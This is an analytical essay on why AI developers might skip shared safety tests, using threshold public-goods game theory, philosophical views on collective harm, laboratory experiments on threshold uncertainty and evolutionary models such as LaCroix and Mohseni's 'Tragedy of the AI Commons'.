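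By Kagan's reasoning, a consequentialist could accept a skip that the developer knows will change nothing. He imagines that the "Friends of Chicken Consumption" phone him and prove that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. His own purchase would be the 67th and would change nothing, so he accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it, at least if it doesn't encourage others to eat chicken.

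### The developer's loss and everyone's loss

So far the calculation has included everyone's losses, but a developer that cares only about profit will consider only its own. In the mixed equilibria, the developer's own expected loss from a skip equals what it saves, so it is indifferent between skipping and not skipping, even though a skip does an expected harm of 30. If its chance of being pivotal were slightly below 25 per cent, it would do better by skipping.

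The table shows how high a developer's chance of being pivotal must be before the expected losses from a skip exceed the savings, depending on whose losses count. The last column gives the corresponding range for the probability that each of the other four developers skips, assuming they decide independently.

| Losses that count | Loss if the harm occurs | Chance of being pivotal at which a skip breaks even | Rivals' probability of skipping for which a skip costs more than it saves |
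|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 4 | 25% | 29% to 71% |
| All five developers' | 20 | 5% | 10% to 90% |
| The developers' and the public's | 120 | 0.8% | 4% to 96% |

If each rival has a 15 per cent chance of skipping, for instance, a developer gains by skipping even though the skip does more harm than good, both to society and to the five developers as a group. Making a skip harmless takes much more slack, and much more certainty about rivals, than making it worthwhile for the developer.

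The gap would be wider if the public stood to lose more than the assumed 100, and narrower if customers benefited from an earlier release. Askell and her coauthors point out that much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought the product, which suggests that the gap is large. More trust between developers would not close it, because a developer that is sure its rivals will comply has even less reason of its own to run the tests.

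A developer is also not a neutral judge of its own chance of being pivotal. It is hard to establish whether that chance is 0.5 or 2 per cent, but the difference determines whether a skip that saves 1 does more harm than good. Notes on Glover's paper in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) mention the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour by claiming that it makes no difference, and the rather drastic remedy of keeping the idea secret from most people.

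### When the harm will occur anyway

If three of the other four developers are certain to skip, the fifth has no chance of being pivotal, and the expected-effect reply gives it no reason to comply. Chappell accepts this in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), arguing that if everyone else is determined to cause the harm, a lone attempt to cooperate is pointless and the fault lies with the others. He thinks a moral theory has a problem only if people who all follow it successfully still cause collective harm.

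The example seems to be such a case when all five developers skip the test. If the other four skip, each developer does what is best for society by skipping too, because its test would prevent nothing. Yet together they save 5 and cause a loss of 120. If one developer blames the other four, each of them can offer the same excuse. Chappell's earlier *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) also discusses the philosopher Donald Regan's point that everyone can act rightly in this sense while the result is bad.

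Excusing a skip because it probably changes nothing also creates a perverse incentive. Budolfson imagines farmers who deliberately create more waste so that no single purchase affects how many animals they raise, and customers can buy meat with a clear conscience. A developer could similarly excuse its own skip by first persuading three others to skip.

Parfit proposed judging an act partly by what it does together with other acts. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed, neither shooter made a difference, but together they killed the victim. Parfit attributes such a harm to the smallest group that could have prevented it by acting differently. With five skips, any three of the five developers could have prevented the harm. The rule does not single out one group of three, but each developer belongs to several such groups. Kagan doubts that this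 settles what an individual should do. Even if the five have a duty as a group to run the tests, it is unclear whether one of them has that duty individually when the others ignore it.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, distinguishes accounts like Parfit's, which appeal to participation in a group, from accounts that appeal to fairness. On a fairness account, the group has an obligation and it is unfair to leave others to fulfil it. This explains well why it is objectionable for two developers to skip the tests while three run them, even though no harm occurs. It explains less about a developer that skips when everyone else does, because nobody is left to be treated unfairly.

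Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, criticises Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren's participation account, which holds that people participate if they add to whatever causes the outcome, even if their own addition changes nothing that matters. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, enough for three bars. A third has only a quarter, which wouldn't buy another bar. On the participation account, this person has a moral reason to put the quarter in, which Nefsky finds implausible.

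She adds that if useless contributions count, a token one is as good as a full one. In another of Parfit's examples, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. If participation is all that matters, a drop would count as much as a pint, but the men would stay thirsty if everyone gave only a drop. A developer could likewise take part in the shared tests by submitting one trivial result.

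Nefsky separates "open" cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, from "closed" cases, where it is already settled. If a machine were certain to fill the water cart anyway, there would be less reason to add a pint, but participation gives the same reason in both cases. She thinks that even the last of the Harmless Torturers should not turn the dial when the full harm is inevitable, but that the reason not to associate oneself with an inevitable harm differs from the reason to help prevent an avoidable one.

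Nefsky proposes that, while an outcome is still open, an act can help to bring it about without making a difference to it. She first set out this view in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*. Asker argues that it fails by the standards Nefsky sets for others. If Asker is right, expected effects are still the clearest reason to comply while the outcome is open. Once the outcome is settled, the remaining reasons are a promise or a refusal to be part of the harm.

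A developer can be sure that its skip changes nothing only if the others' choices are fixed, and it will seldom know that before the models are released. Suppose it has heard that three rivals are skipping, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them will change its mind. Complying then has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 120 = 1.2, which is more than the test costs. The developer's own share of that benefit is only 0.04, so it will still skip if it considers only its profits.

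## Known and unknown thresholds, in theory and in experiments

So far the five developers have known that the third skip causes the harm. Real developers would have at best a rough idea of how many skips their shared tests can tolerate. Suppose the five think the threshold, T, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. They would then put the chance of harm at 20 per cent with one skip, 40 per cent with two and 100 per cent with five.

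Each skip now adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to every developer's expected loss, which is less than the 1 a developer saves by skipping. Skipping is therefore dominant, and the threshold game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoffs are the same as in the earlier version, where the loss built up evenly. The only difference is that each skip raises the chance of the whole loss instead of causing part of it.

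This kind of doubt also undermines the argument that a skip is harmless. Whatever the others do, each skip now has a one-in-five chance of triggering the harm, so its expected harm, including the public's losses, is 24. But the developer no longer has a selfish reason to comply.

The result changes when the developers are less uncertain about T. Suppose they know that T is 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The first skip is safe and gains 1. A second skip also gains 1 but adds a one-in-three chance of losing 4, an expected loss of about 1.33, so a developer that expects exactly one other to skip does better by complying. There is therefore an equilibrium in which one developer skips and the harm never occurs. Universal skipping is still an equilibrium.

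In general, a developer that expects k others to skip has a reason to comply only if

L × P(T = k + 1) ≥ s.

In the example, a developer will hold back only if the next skip has at least a 25 per cent chance of triggering the harm. If no value of T is that likely, all five skip. When all the possible values of T are equally likely, a developer will hold back only if there are no more than L/s = 4 values.

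An equilibrium with few skips can still exist when T has a wide range of possible values, if one value is much more likely than the others. If T is 3 with a probability of 60 per cent, and 1, 2, 4 or 5 with a probability of 10 per cent each, two skips is again an equilibrium, because a third skip would add 2.4 to the expected loss. But there is a 20 per cent chance that T is 1 or 2, in which case two skips are already enough to cause the harm.

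### When doubt makes developers more careful

In the best equilibrium, three developers comply when T is known to be 3, and four comply when T is known only to lie between 2 and 4. McBride (2006) studied this effect in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* by adding an unknown threshold to Palfrey and Rosenthal's game. He found that more uncertainty leads to more contributions in equilibrium if the public good is valuable enough. His 2004 working paper of the same title also shows that more uncertainty leads to fewer contributions if the good is worth little.

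The table applies his reasoning to the five developers. It shows how many comply in the equilibrium with the most compliance, for three sizes of the loss L.

| Loss to each developer | T is 3 | T is 2, 3 or 4 | T is any number from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Uncertainty about the threshold means that fewer skips could cause harm, which gives more developers a reason to comply. But it also makes any particular number of skips less likely to be the critical one, which weakens that reason. If the loss is large, even a small chance of causing it is enough to deter a developer from skipping. With a loss of 6 and the widest range of possible thresholds, each skip adds 1.2 to the expected loss, so complying is dominant and universal skipping is no longer an equilibrium.

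Only the developer's own loss matters in this table. Raising it from 4 to slightly more than 5 would turn the worst case into the best one, at least if T could be any number from 1 to 5.

Uncertainty about the threshold T can make harm more likely when developers cannot agree on who skips, even if it increases compliance in the best equilibrium. In the better mixed equilibrium, each developer skips about 30 per cent of the time when T is uncertain and lies between 2 and 4, hardly more often than when T is known to be 3. But the chance of harm rises from 14 to 22 per cent, because two skips may now be enough to cause it.

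The outlook is worse when people can choose how much to contribute. In Nitzan and Romano's *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990), contributors do not know what the good will cost, and often every equilibrium provides too little of it. For some probability distributions this happens even with arbitrarily little uncertainty, and with enough uncertainty it always happens. Contributors stop once another euro is worth less than a euro to them, even if it would be worth much more to the group. A developer that can run a shorter or weaker test has a similar choice.

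In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) tested his predictions on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each of about 30 rounds, the computer put the students in groups of five and gave each student one token to keep or spend. If enough members spent their tokens, everyone in the group received a reward, worth three tokens in some sessions and six in others. The required number was either always 3, a random number from 2 to 4, or a random number from 1 to 5. For these three cases, which are the same as in the table, the theory predicts three, four and five contributors when the reward is six tokens.

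The results only weakly supported the theory. Contributions often rose with uncertainty when the reward was high and fell when it was low, but not in every comparison. McBride also asked the students how many others they expected to contribute, and used their answers to calculate how likely each thought their own token was to decide the result. Those who thought this more likely contributed more often, though they did not follow the rule that would have maximised their earnings. They seem to have understood that the chance of deciding the result mattered, without working out exactly how much.

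Other experiments, which McBride reviews, are less encouraging. Wit and Wilke (1998) and Au (2004) had people contribute one after another, and Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling (1998) had them contribute at the same time. In all three, people contributed less when the threshold was more uncertain. Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001) found that uncertainty could raise contributions if the average threshold was low, but reduced them if it was high.

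### Doubt about the loss itself

Developers could also know that the third skip causes the harm without knowing how bad it would be. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The average is still 4, so a developer that cares about its average payoff makes the same choice as before. The same is true if three skips create a 50% chance of a loss of 8. In both cases, a developer that expects exactly two others to skip knows that its choice determines whether the danger arises.

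A lower probability matters if the loss doesn't grow to offset it. If three skipped tests cause a loss of 4 with probability p, the equilibria with two skipped tests exist only if 4p is greater than 1. When p is below 25 per cent, a developer would rather risk the loss than run the test.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the collective-risk dilemma, a threshold game in which all players risk losing their money if the group misses a joint target. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group had to collect €120 by the end. If it did, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. Otherwise, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

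A player who gave €2 every round would keep €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with what a player would keep on average if nobody gave anything, and shows how many groups reached the target.

| Probability of loss after missing the target | Kept by each player if all give €2 a round | Average kept if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |
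| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |

At 10 per cent, players did better on average by ignoring the target, so missing it was not a failure of cooperation, at least if money was all that mattered to them. At 50 per cent, equal contributions were no better on average than doing nothing. Only the 90 per cent version tests whether people can avoid a loss when doing so clearly leaves them better off, and half the groups in it still missed a target they knew exactly. It is also an equilibrium in that version for everyone to give nothing, because a single player can contribute at most €40, too little to reach the target alone.

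Experience may help groups reach the target. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had 15 new groups play the 90 per cent version three times in a row. Nine groups reached the target in the first game and 13 in the third, although the increase was not statistically significant. Developers would not get this kind of practice with a danger that can happen only once.

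### What happens when only the location is unknown

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that compared the two kinds of doubt directly, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg playing in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. After practice rounds, the students played once for real. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

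Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the threshold was 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel on the computer determined the unknown values after the students had bought their chips.

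Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, and all ten did when they were unsure only about its size. When they did not know the threshold, every group suffered the loss. Only one of the ten groups in the third version and three in the fourth bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the best chance was 20 per cent.

The two failures in the first version were each caused by a single student who bought far fewer chips than promised. Most of the others aimed for exactly 15 chips each, which left no room for anyone to fall short. In the running example, this corresponds to T = 1.

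The incentives explain much of the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 149 chips, one more chip costs €1 and prevents a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns each member. The chip is worth €2 to all ten members combined, so the group should buy 200 chips, but no member gains by buying the expensive ones.

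Talking did not solve this problem. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, groups on average proposed a total of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. The students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Still, groups bought well more than the zero chips expected of purely self-interested students, and many students bought their ten cheap chips even though they would have earned more by buying none.

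Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold cooperation can withstand in the same game. An expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95 to its buyer, after the €0.05 it earns. If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, the chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/w, so buying it pays only if w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. They predicted that groups would avoid the loss with a range of ten chips but not with a range of 20.

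| Possible thresholds | Reduction in the buyer's expected loss from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups with thresholds from 145 to 155 each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 20 chips, no group avoided it. This is good evidence that a fairly small change in uncertainty about the threshold can have a large effect, as the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment and appear to come from the same groups, so this is not quite an independent confirmation of that experiment.

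The figure of 15.8 depends on the prices and losses in this game. The corresponding limit in the running example is four possible values of T, and it would be higher if developers had more to lose or tests cost less. AI developers would therefore need to know their threshold precisely enough for the next skip to be a real threat to the developer considering it, which need not mean to within about 10 per cent.

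### Several rounds and a late warning

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for real only once, so they could not see others' contributions and react. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, spread the decision over ten rounds. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, put them in groups of six and gave each person $40. As in Milinski's game, players could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. Players in groups that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

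Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In two other versions, groups started with this wide range but unexpectedly learned after round 5 that the threshold was between $84 and $156 in one version, and between $108 and $132 in the other.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
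|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Doubt about the threshold again reduced contributions, but cooperation didn't collapse. For the version with lasting doubt, Hurlstone and colleagues calculated an equilibrium contribution of only about $11 per group, but groups contributed $101 on average, close to the best amount for the group as a whole. An earlier experiment by Dannenberg and others, with the same rules for the known threshold and the unchanged wide range, had similar results. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and their average chance of success was about 42 per cent when they did not.

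Repeated rounds may explain why people contributed more than in the poker-chip game, since they could see whether others were contributing. But the success rates are hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range started at 100 chips, so a group that bought 77 had no chance. In the Australian game the range started at zero, so every dollar improved the group's chances.

Groups given the narrower warning contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups given no warning. Their chance of success was also higher, at 61 per cent compared with 42, but with ten groups in each version this difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, though this required just $22 from each player.

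Hurlstone and colleagues find this lack of caution worrying, but it is what one would expect from self-interested players. They calculate an equilibrium of about $125 for these groups, because contributing the last few dollars would have cost a player more than it gained them. Developers who agreed on a best estimate of T might similarly treat it as a target and leave no margin for error.

An uncertain threshold may still be better than no threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people contribute more to avoid a threshold whose location they don't know than to avoid harm that builds up gradually. The simple theory does not always predict this difference, because wide uncertainty about the threshold can produce exactly the same incentives as gradual harm.

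### Unequal players and announced intentions

The five developers in the example have the same costs and losses, but actual developers differ in both. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied unequal wealth with 240 students in groups of six. They used Milinski's target of €120 and a 50 per cent chance of losing everything, but the computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for every player. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, leaving the first three with €28 each and the others with €40.

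In half the groups of each type, players could announce after round 3, and again after round 7, how much they intended to give. The announcements were not binding.

| Groups | Reached the target without announcements | Reached the target with announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The poorer players had little reason to pay €2 in each of the remaining seven rounds. If they did and the group succeeded, they would keep €14, but they would also keep €14 on average if nobody gave anything more. An unequal group therefore needed its richer players to give more than an equal share of what was still missing. In round 4, the first in which they had a choice, the richer players gave an average of €3.17 in the unequal groups that succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Ninety per cent of the poorer players agreed that the richer ones should contribute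 more, but only 62 per cent of the richer ones did.

Announcements seem to have helped, but with only ten groups of each kind, even the increase from two successes to six could be due to chance. On average, players gave about as much as they had announced. But in the poker-chip game, most students broke their pledges when the threshold was unknown, so a promise with no penalty for breaking it is probably useful mainly when people already have a reason to keep it. A developer's announcement that it will take part in shared tests should therefore be more credible if everyone knows that its absence would matter.

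Later experiments give conflicting results on whether inequality makes groups less likely to reach the target. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) review several of them in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*. In a 2013 experiment by Burton-Chellew and others, 87 per cent of equal groups reached the target, compared with 62 per cent of groups with unequal wealth. In Brown and Kroll's 2017 experiment, 60 per cent of equal groups and 70 per cent of unequal groups reached it when players knew both the threshold and the probability of loss.

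Waichman and colleagues also ran a version in which some players stood to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money and others 60 per cent. Groups with these unequal losses succeeded significantly more often than equal groups. Unequal wealth made no significant difference, whether or not the poorer players also faced the larger losses. So differences among developers may be less of an obstacle than Tavoni's results suggest.

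Even players who start out equal rarely share the cost equally. In early 2023, Milinski and Innocenti ran the 90 per cent version with 540 students in 90 groups (*Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*). In two-thirds of the groups, players also lost money during the game if their group fell behind. This raised contributions only temporarily, and the groups that faced these losses reached the final target no more often than the rest.

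Milinski and Innocenti call players who gave less than £20, an equal share of the target, "extortioners". The others did best by making up the shortfall, since they would otherwise have lost nearly everything. When too many players held back, the rest could not cover for them and the group missed the target. The same incentive to cover for others sustains the equilibria with two skips in the running example.

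### From students to companies

When groups in these experiments differ only in what they know about the threshold but behave very differently, that knowledge is the likely cause. Barrett and Dannenberg did not mention climate change to their students, so the result does not depend on views about the climate. A company that asks whether its absence from a test will matter faces the same kind of calculation, and may well make it more carefully than a student.

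The success rates in these experiments do not apply directly to AI developers. A student who could lose €15 or €40 may gamble out of curiosity, or be generous because little money is at stake. The students who faced an unknown threshold gave far more than predicted for self-interested players. A company with investors to satisfy might not, but it may also have a reputation to protect and, unlike the students, can sign contracts.

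Company executives also decide on behalf of others. Milinski and colleagues studied this kind of decision in 2016 by dividing groups of 18 students into six teams of three, with one representative playing for each team. In the first game, 33 per cent of these groups reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which six players decided for themselves. A computer had chosen the first representatives at random, so elections did not cause the difference. When the teams then voted, they tended to re-elect representatives who had contributed less. If shareholders behave similarly, experiments in which people play for themselves may overstate how well companies would cooperate.

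The laboratory games also leave out some of the pressure on AI developers. In these games, no player gains from another's loss, but a developer that defects may overtake one that complies. Some laboratory experiments model races that include this advantage, but they raise separate questions.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the students knew how uncertain they were. The experimenters told them the lowest and highest possible thresholds and that every value in between was equally likely. Nobody can give AI developers such a range, and each developer may believe whatever makes its own skip look safe. If all five are convinced that T is 4 when it is really 3, they can settle into an equilibrium with three skips that looks safe but causes the harm.

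## How skipping spreads from one developer to the next

A developer may skip the tests because others already have. Its investors may ask why it alone is delaying a release, or it may conclude that the tests matter less than it thought. A developer's personal threshold is the number of others that must skip before it does too, and it depends on that developer's costs, beliefs and scruples. This threshold differs from the critical number, T, at which the harm occurs. T depends on how many absences the tests can tolerate and is the same for all five developers.

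If T is 3, three developers can cause the harm by skipping independently. If personal thresholds are low, one skip that does no damage by itself can lead to five.

### Personal thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed this idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter warned against inferring people's preferences from what a crowd does.

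The same can happen with five developers. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first developer skips, which prompts the second to skip, and so on until all five have skipped. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the cascade stops after one skip. The table shows the effects of some other small changes.

| Personal thresholds | Final number of skips | Harm if T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
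| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | No |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | No |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | No |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | Yes |

In the first row, four of the five developers would have complied if nobody else had skipped, but an observer who saw only the result might think none of the five cared about safety. In the last row, the cascade stops too late to prevent the harm.

A developer in the running example that cares only about its own payoff complies only when exactly two others skip, so it has no single threshold. If all developers comply at first, two will then skip and the rest will keep complying. If a third skips by mistake, each of the three would do better by complying, while each of the other two would do better by skipping. If one of the three switches first, the group returns to two skips. If one of the other two switches first, there are four skips, and the last developer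 will skip as well.

Skips count towards T whether or not anyone notices them, but they spread only if other developers see or suspect them. In the first row of the table, the cascade would never start if the first developer hid its skip. It could start without any skip if the second developer wrongly believed that a rival had skipped.

### Schelling's curves

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) had already studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. He begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets, even after a stick injured Boston player Teddy Green's brain. One player told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

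Schelling draws a curve for each of two options, showing how its payoff changes with the number of other people who choose each one. For any given number, people prefer the option with the higher curve. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, the curve for defecting is always higher.

If a developer does better by complying when few others comply, and by skipping when many do, the point where the curves cross is stable. The group tends towards it, with some developers complying and others skipping. If a developer does better by complying only when many others comply, the crossing is an unstable tipping point, and everyone ends up either complying or skipping, depending on which side of it the group starts. In the running example the curves cross twice, a shape that Schelling also draws. The stable crossing is between one and two other developers skipping, and the tipping point is between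 two and three.

Schelling also defines k, the smallest number of people who would benefit from cooperating together even if nobody else did. In the running example k is 3, because three developers that comply get 0 each instead of −3, even if the other two continue to skip. If all five are skipping, one or two developers that returned to the tests would only make themselves worse off. If three returned together, they would have no reason to skip again, and the other two would have no reason to join them.

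In other games, k people can gain by cooperating even though each would gain more by leaving the group. Cooperating may become the better choice for everyone only when more than k people do it, and a small population may never have enough cooperators. Schelling concludes that some prisoner's dilemmas are tipping games with too few players. For example, if each developer preferred to comply only once six others did, five developers would face a prisoner's dilemma, while ten could reach a stable state in which all comply.

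He mostly assumes that people can see what others choose and can change their own choice with little difficulty. He calls this a special case, and often an easy one. Developers may learn about a skipped test only after a model's release, when it is too late to reverse their own decisions.

### Tipping in a large population

To follow how skipping spreads, suppose there are many developers and chance repeatedly puts them into groups of five. Each group plays the running example's game. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff with that of another developer and tends to copy the one that is doing better. If a share q of all developers skip, the average gain from skipping is

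1 − 4 × 6 × q² × (1 − q)².

Skipping spreads when this is positive and declines when it is negative.

| Share of developers that skip | Average gain from skipping | Chance of harm in a group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 1% |
| 29% | 0 | 14% |
| 50% | −0.50 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.38 | 68% |
| 71% | 0 | 86% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 99% |

If a few developers skip, more will copy them until the share reaches about 29 per cent. If the share is between 29 and 71 per cent, it falls back to 29. Above 71 per cent, it rises until everyone skips. The one-off game's two mixed equilibria are at 29 and 71 per cent. Copying leads to the first but not the second, which is the tipping point.

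Skipping can therefore be in decline even while it is common enough to cause harm in most groups. When 60 per cent of developers skip, two groups in three suffer the harm, but so many developers are pivotal that those who comply do better on average. The decline would not help if the harm were so severe that no developer had a chance to learn from it.

The tipping point also moves when the payoffs change. If the loss L falls from 4 to 3, the stable share of skips rises to 38 per cent and the tipping point falls to 62 per cent. If L falls to just below 2.67, both disappear and every developer ends up skipping. Raising L back to 4 would not restore compliance, because at least 29 per cent of developers would then have to start complying at about the same time. If developers came to underestimate the danger, correcting that belief later might not be enough to restore compliance.

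### When the risk of loss keeps cooperation alive

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) applies this kind of analysis to the collective-risk dilemma. In this version, each member of a group of N contributes either a fraction c of an endowment or nothing. If fewer than M contribute, then with probability r every member loses what they have left.

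The share of cooperators grows when they do better on average than defectors. The result depends only on the group size, on M, and on the ratio c/r, which corresponds to s/L in the running example. In one of the paper's cases, groups have six members, three of whom must contribute a tenth of their endowment. Solving the equations for this case gives the following shares.

| Risk of loss if a group fails | Cooperation survives only if it starts above | It then settles at |
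|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | Never survives | 0% |

Cooperation dies out from any starting point once the risk falls below about 29 per cent. This roughly matches Milinski's experiments, in which groups did much worse when the risk was low.

A stricter threshold makes more players necessary but also makes cooperation harder to start. If five of the six players must contribute and loss is certain otherwise, cooperation settles at 98 per cent instead of 74, but it survives only if it starts above 43 per cent instead of 12.

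The starting point matters less in small populations. Santos and Pacheco also simulate 50 players who occasionally make mistakes or try another strategy at random, which can carry the population past the tipping point. When the risk is high, the population spends most of its time with cooperators in the majority, wherever it started. Cooperation is also more likely when some players belong to many groups and others to few, because a well-connected cooperator who does well can influence players in many smaller groups.

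In the running example, a developer that skips always ends with 1 more than one that complies, but if it is pivotal, it may still end with less than if it had complied. Santos and Pacheco overlook this when they write that rational players who face the game only once will defect because defectors do better than cooperators in the same group.

If developers copied whoever did best in their own group of five, they would always copy one that skipped. Cooperation survives in these models because players compare themselves with others across the whole population, and groups with more cooperators tend to do better. If the five leading developers are the only group, they have no group with more cooperators to learn from.

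### *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) use a similar model to study when researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines for AI research, even though doing so takes time and money and nobody can enforce them. They cite a survey that found at least 84 documents containing such guidelines.

The model has 100 researchers working in groups of size N, such as laboratories or university departments. Each starts with an endowment b. A researcher who cooperates by following the guidelines gives up a fraction c of it, and one who defects gives up nothing. A group succeeds if at least a fraction p* of its members cooperate, rounded up to a whole number of people. If it fails, then with probability r every member loses a fraction m of the endowment. Both r and m represent researchers' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong.

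| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher cooperates | b(1 − c) | b(1 − rm − c) |
| Researcher defects | b | b(1 − rm) |

The running example is this game with b = 8, c = 1/8, rm = 1/2, p* = 0.6 and N = 5. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, failure lowers it by 4, and a group needs three cooperators to avoid failure.

Researchers change their behaviour by imitation. The model repeatedly picks one researcher at random and another as a possible role model. If their strategies have average payoffs πf and πr, the first researcher copies the role model with probability

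1 / (1 + e^(λ(πf − πr))).

The number λ determines how much payoffs affect the researcher's choice to copy the role model. LaCroix and Mohseni set λ to 5 and b to 1. The researcher then copies the role model's strategy with a probability of 62 per cent if it earns 0.1 more than the researcher's own, 50 per cent if it earns the same, and 38 per cent if it earns 0.1 less. The model also includes some random changes of strategy, which could represent mistakes or experiments.

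LaCroix and Mohseni find four possible outcomes. In one, universal defection is the only stable state, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In two others, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, and random events can move the population between them. The population spends most of its time near universal defection in one of these outcomes and near the mixture in the other. In the fourth, which is rare, universal cooperation is the only stable state. The running example has two stable states, so a population playing it would also move between them.

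A lower cost and greater perceived danger both make cooperation more likely. Danger matters only through the product rm, because the researchers in the model care only about average payoffs. People who especially fear a catastrophe might behave differently.

Cooperation is usually less likely in larger groups because each member is less likely to be pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether enough members cooperate. If at least half must cooperate, cooperation can survive in the model's very large population only if its cost is below 44 per cent of the expected loss in groups of four, 26 per cent in groups of ten and 18 per cent in groups of 20. LaCroix and Mohseni claim to prove that a larger group always weakens the case for cooperating, but rounding creates exceptions. A group of two needs one cooperator, while a group of three needs two because half of three is rounded up. If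 90 per cent of researchers cooperate, a member is pivotal 10 per cent of the time in a group of two and 18 per cent of the time in a group of three.

They also find that cooperation usually succeeds more often when a smaller fraction of the group has to cooperate. Santos and Pacheco find that strict requirements help. Both findings can be true, because a strict requirement can lead to more cooperation where it succeeds and still leave a population stuck near universal defection most of the time. A strict requirement may be better for developers that already comply, while a modest one is probably easier to reach for those that have yet to start.

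LaCroix and Mohseni draw five lessons from the model: keeping the burden of cooperating low, building agreements in small groups, letting people choose whether to join, estimating the dangers accurately, and not combining many demands in one agreement. They apply these to the AI ethics recommendations that UNESCO was then preparing for its 193 member states. Since such a large agreement seemed unlikely to work, they suggested that UNESCO set a common framework and let each state decide how to carry it out.

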